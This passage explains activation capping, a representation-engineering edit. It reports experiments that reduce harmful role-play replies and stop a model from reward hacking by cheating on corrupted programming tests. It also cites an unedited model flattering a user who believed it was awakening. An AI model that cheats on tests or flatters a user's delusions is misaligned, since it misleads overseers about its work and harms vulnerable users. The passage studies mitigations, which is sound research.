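With $\tau = 0$, the second formula is the one-sided removal from the *CASteer* experiments. Capping also allows nonzero thresholds. Applying the cap again changes nothing, so its effect doesn't accumulate across layers as that of constant subtraction does.

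#### Thresholds and results

Lu and colleagues set the threshold from the coefficients of 912,000 replies, both ordinary and in-character. Of the four percentiles they tried (1st, 25th, 50th and 75th), the 25th gave the best balance between safety and ability. It was also close to the ordinary assistant's average, which is a sensible minimum. But many ordinary replies must fall below that average, so the cap probably changes them too. Those changes should mostly be small.

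Capping a single layer had little useful effect. The best settings capped 8 of 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B, all middle to late layers.

The main test used 1,100 prompts that told the model to play a character who would help with something harmful. Capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence. In one replayed conversation, a user became convinced that Qwen was awakening. The unedited model replied, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind", while the capped model hedged.

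A 60% reduction still leaves many harmful replies, because these prompts originally worked 65% to 88% of the time across the models studied. Lu and colleagues seem to have picked the best setting using the same tests they report, so results on new prompts might be somewhat worse. Requests to write in a particular author's voice also lowered the coefficient, so a cap could make a model worse at that kind of writing, which none of the four ability tests measures.

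In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) used a cap to stop Qwen3.5-27B from cheating on programming tasks. They corrupted the tests so that no honest solution could pass. The unedited model cheated on 27% of these tasks. Capping cut this to 3% or less and did not significantly change how many of the original tasks it solved.

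In that experiment, adding an optimised vector to every activation worked better overall than capping, so a smaller edit isn't necessarily better if the direction is good enough. One optimised vector reduced cheating to zero, while the share of original tasks solved rose from 75% to 82%. Giving the model a list of principles against cheating reduced cheating to 2%.

#### Capping compared with the other edits

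For example, four replies might have coefficients of 7, 5, 3 and 1 along a flattery direction, where the first two replies are flattering and the last two are plain. Plain replies in general average 3 and rarely go above 4, so an engineer caps the coefficient at 4.

| Edit | 7 becomes | 5 becomes | 3 becomes | 1 becomes | What the engineer needs to know, besides the direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
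| Projection-out | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Whether zero is close to the neutral level |
| Reflection | −7 | −5 | −3 | −1 | Whether the reversed values represent something desirable |
| Subtracting 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | A strength that suits both flattering and plain replies |
| Capping at 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 | The normal range of coefficients at each edited layer |

Only capping leaves both plain replies unchanged, and only capping keeps all four coefficients within the range of plain text. It reduces both sources of off-target effects without removing either. Lowering a coefficient from 7 to 4 still changes every overlapping concept in proportion to that shift of 3. Capping also leaves the rest of the activation unchanged, so a coefficient typical of plain text may end up alongside other features of a flattering reply, a combination that may have been rare in the model's training.

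The cap can also miss flattery. It would leave a flattering reply with a coefficient of 3.5 unchanged, and lowering the threshold to catch that reply would alter more of the plain replies. A cap does not help if the direction is inverted.

The normal range can be hard to establish because it varies with the kind of text. When Meek and colleagues moved from programming to questions in plain English, they had to set new thresholds using 91 of their 400 examples. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) found a larger mismatch between languages. It compared Qwen3-32B's ordinary replies in 31 languages with thresholds set from English text. The English average was above the minimum, but the averages for all 30 other languages were below it, generally furthest in languages with little text on the web. Using the English cap everywhere would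 therefore alter the typical reply in every language tested except English.
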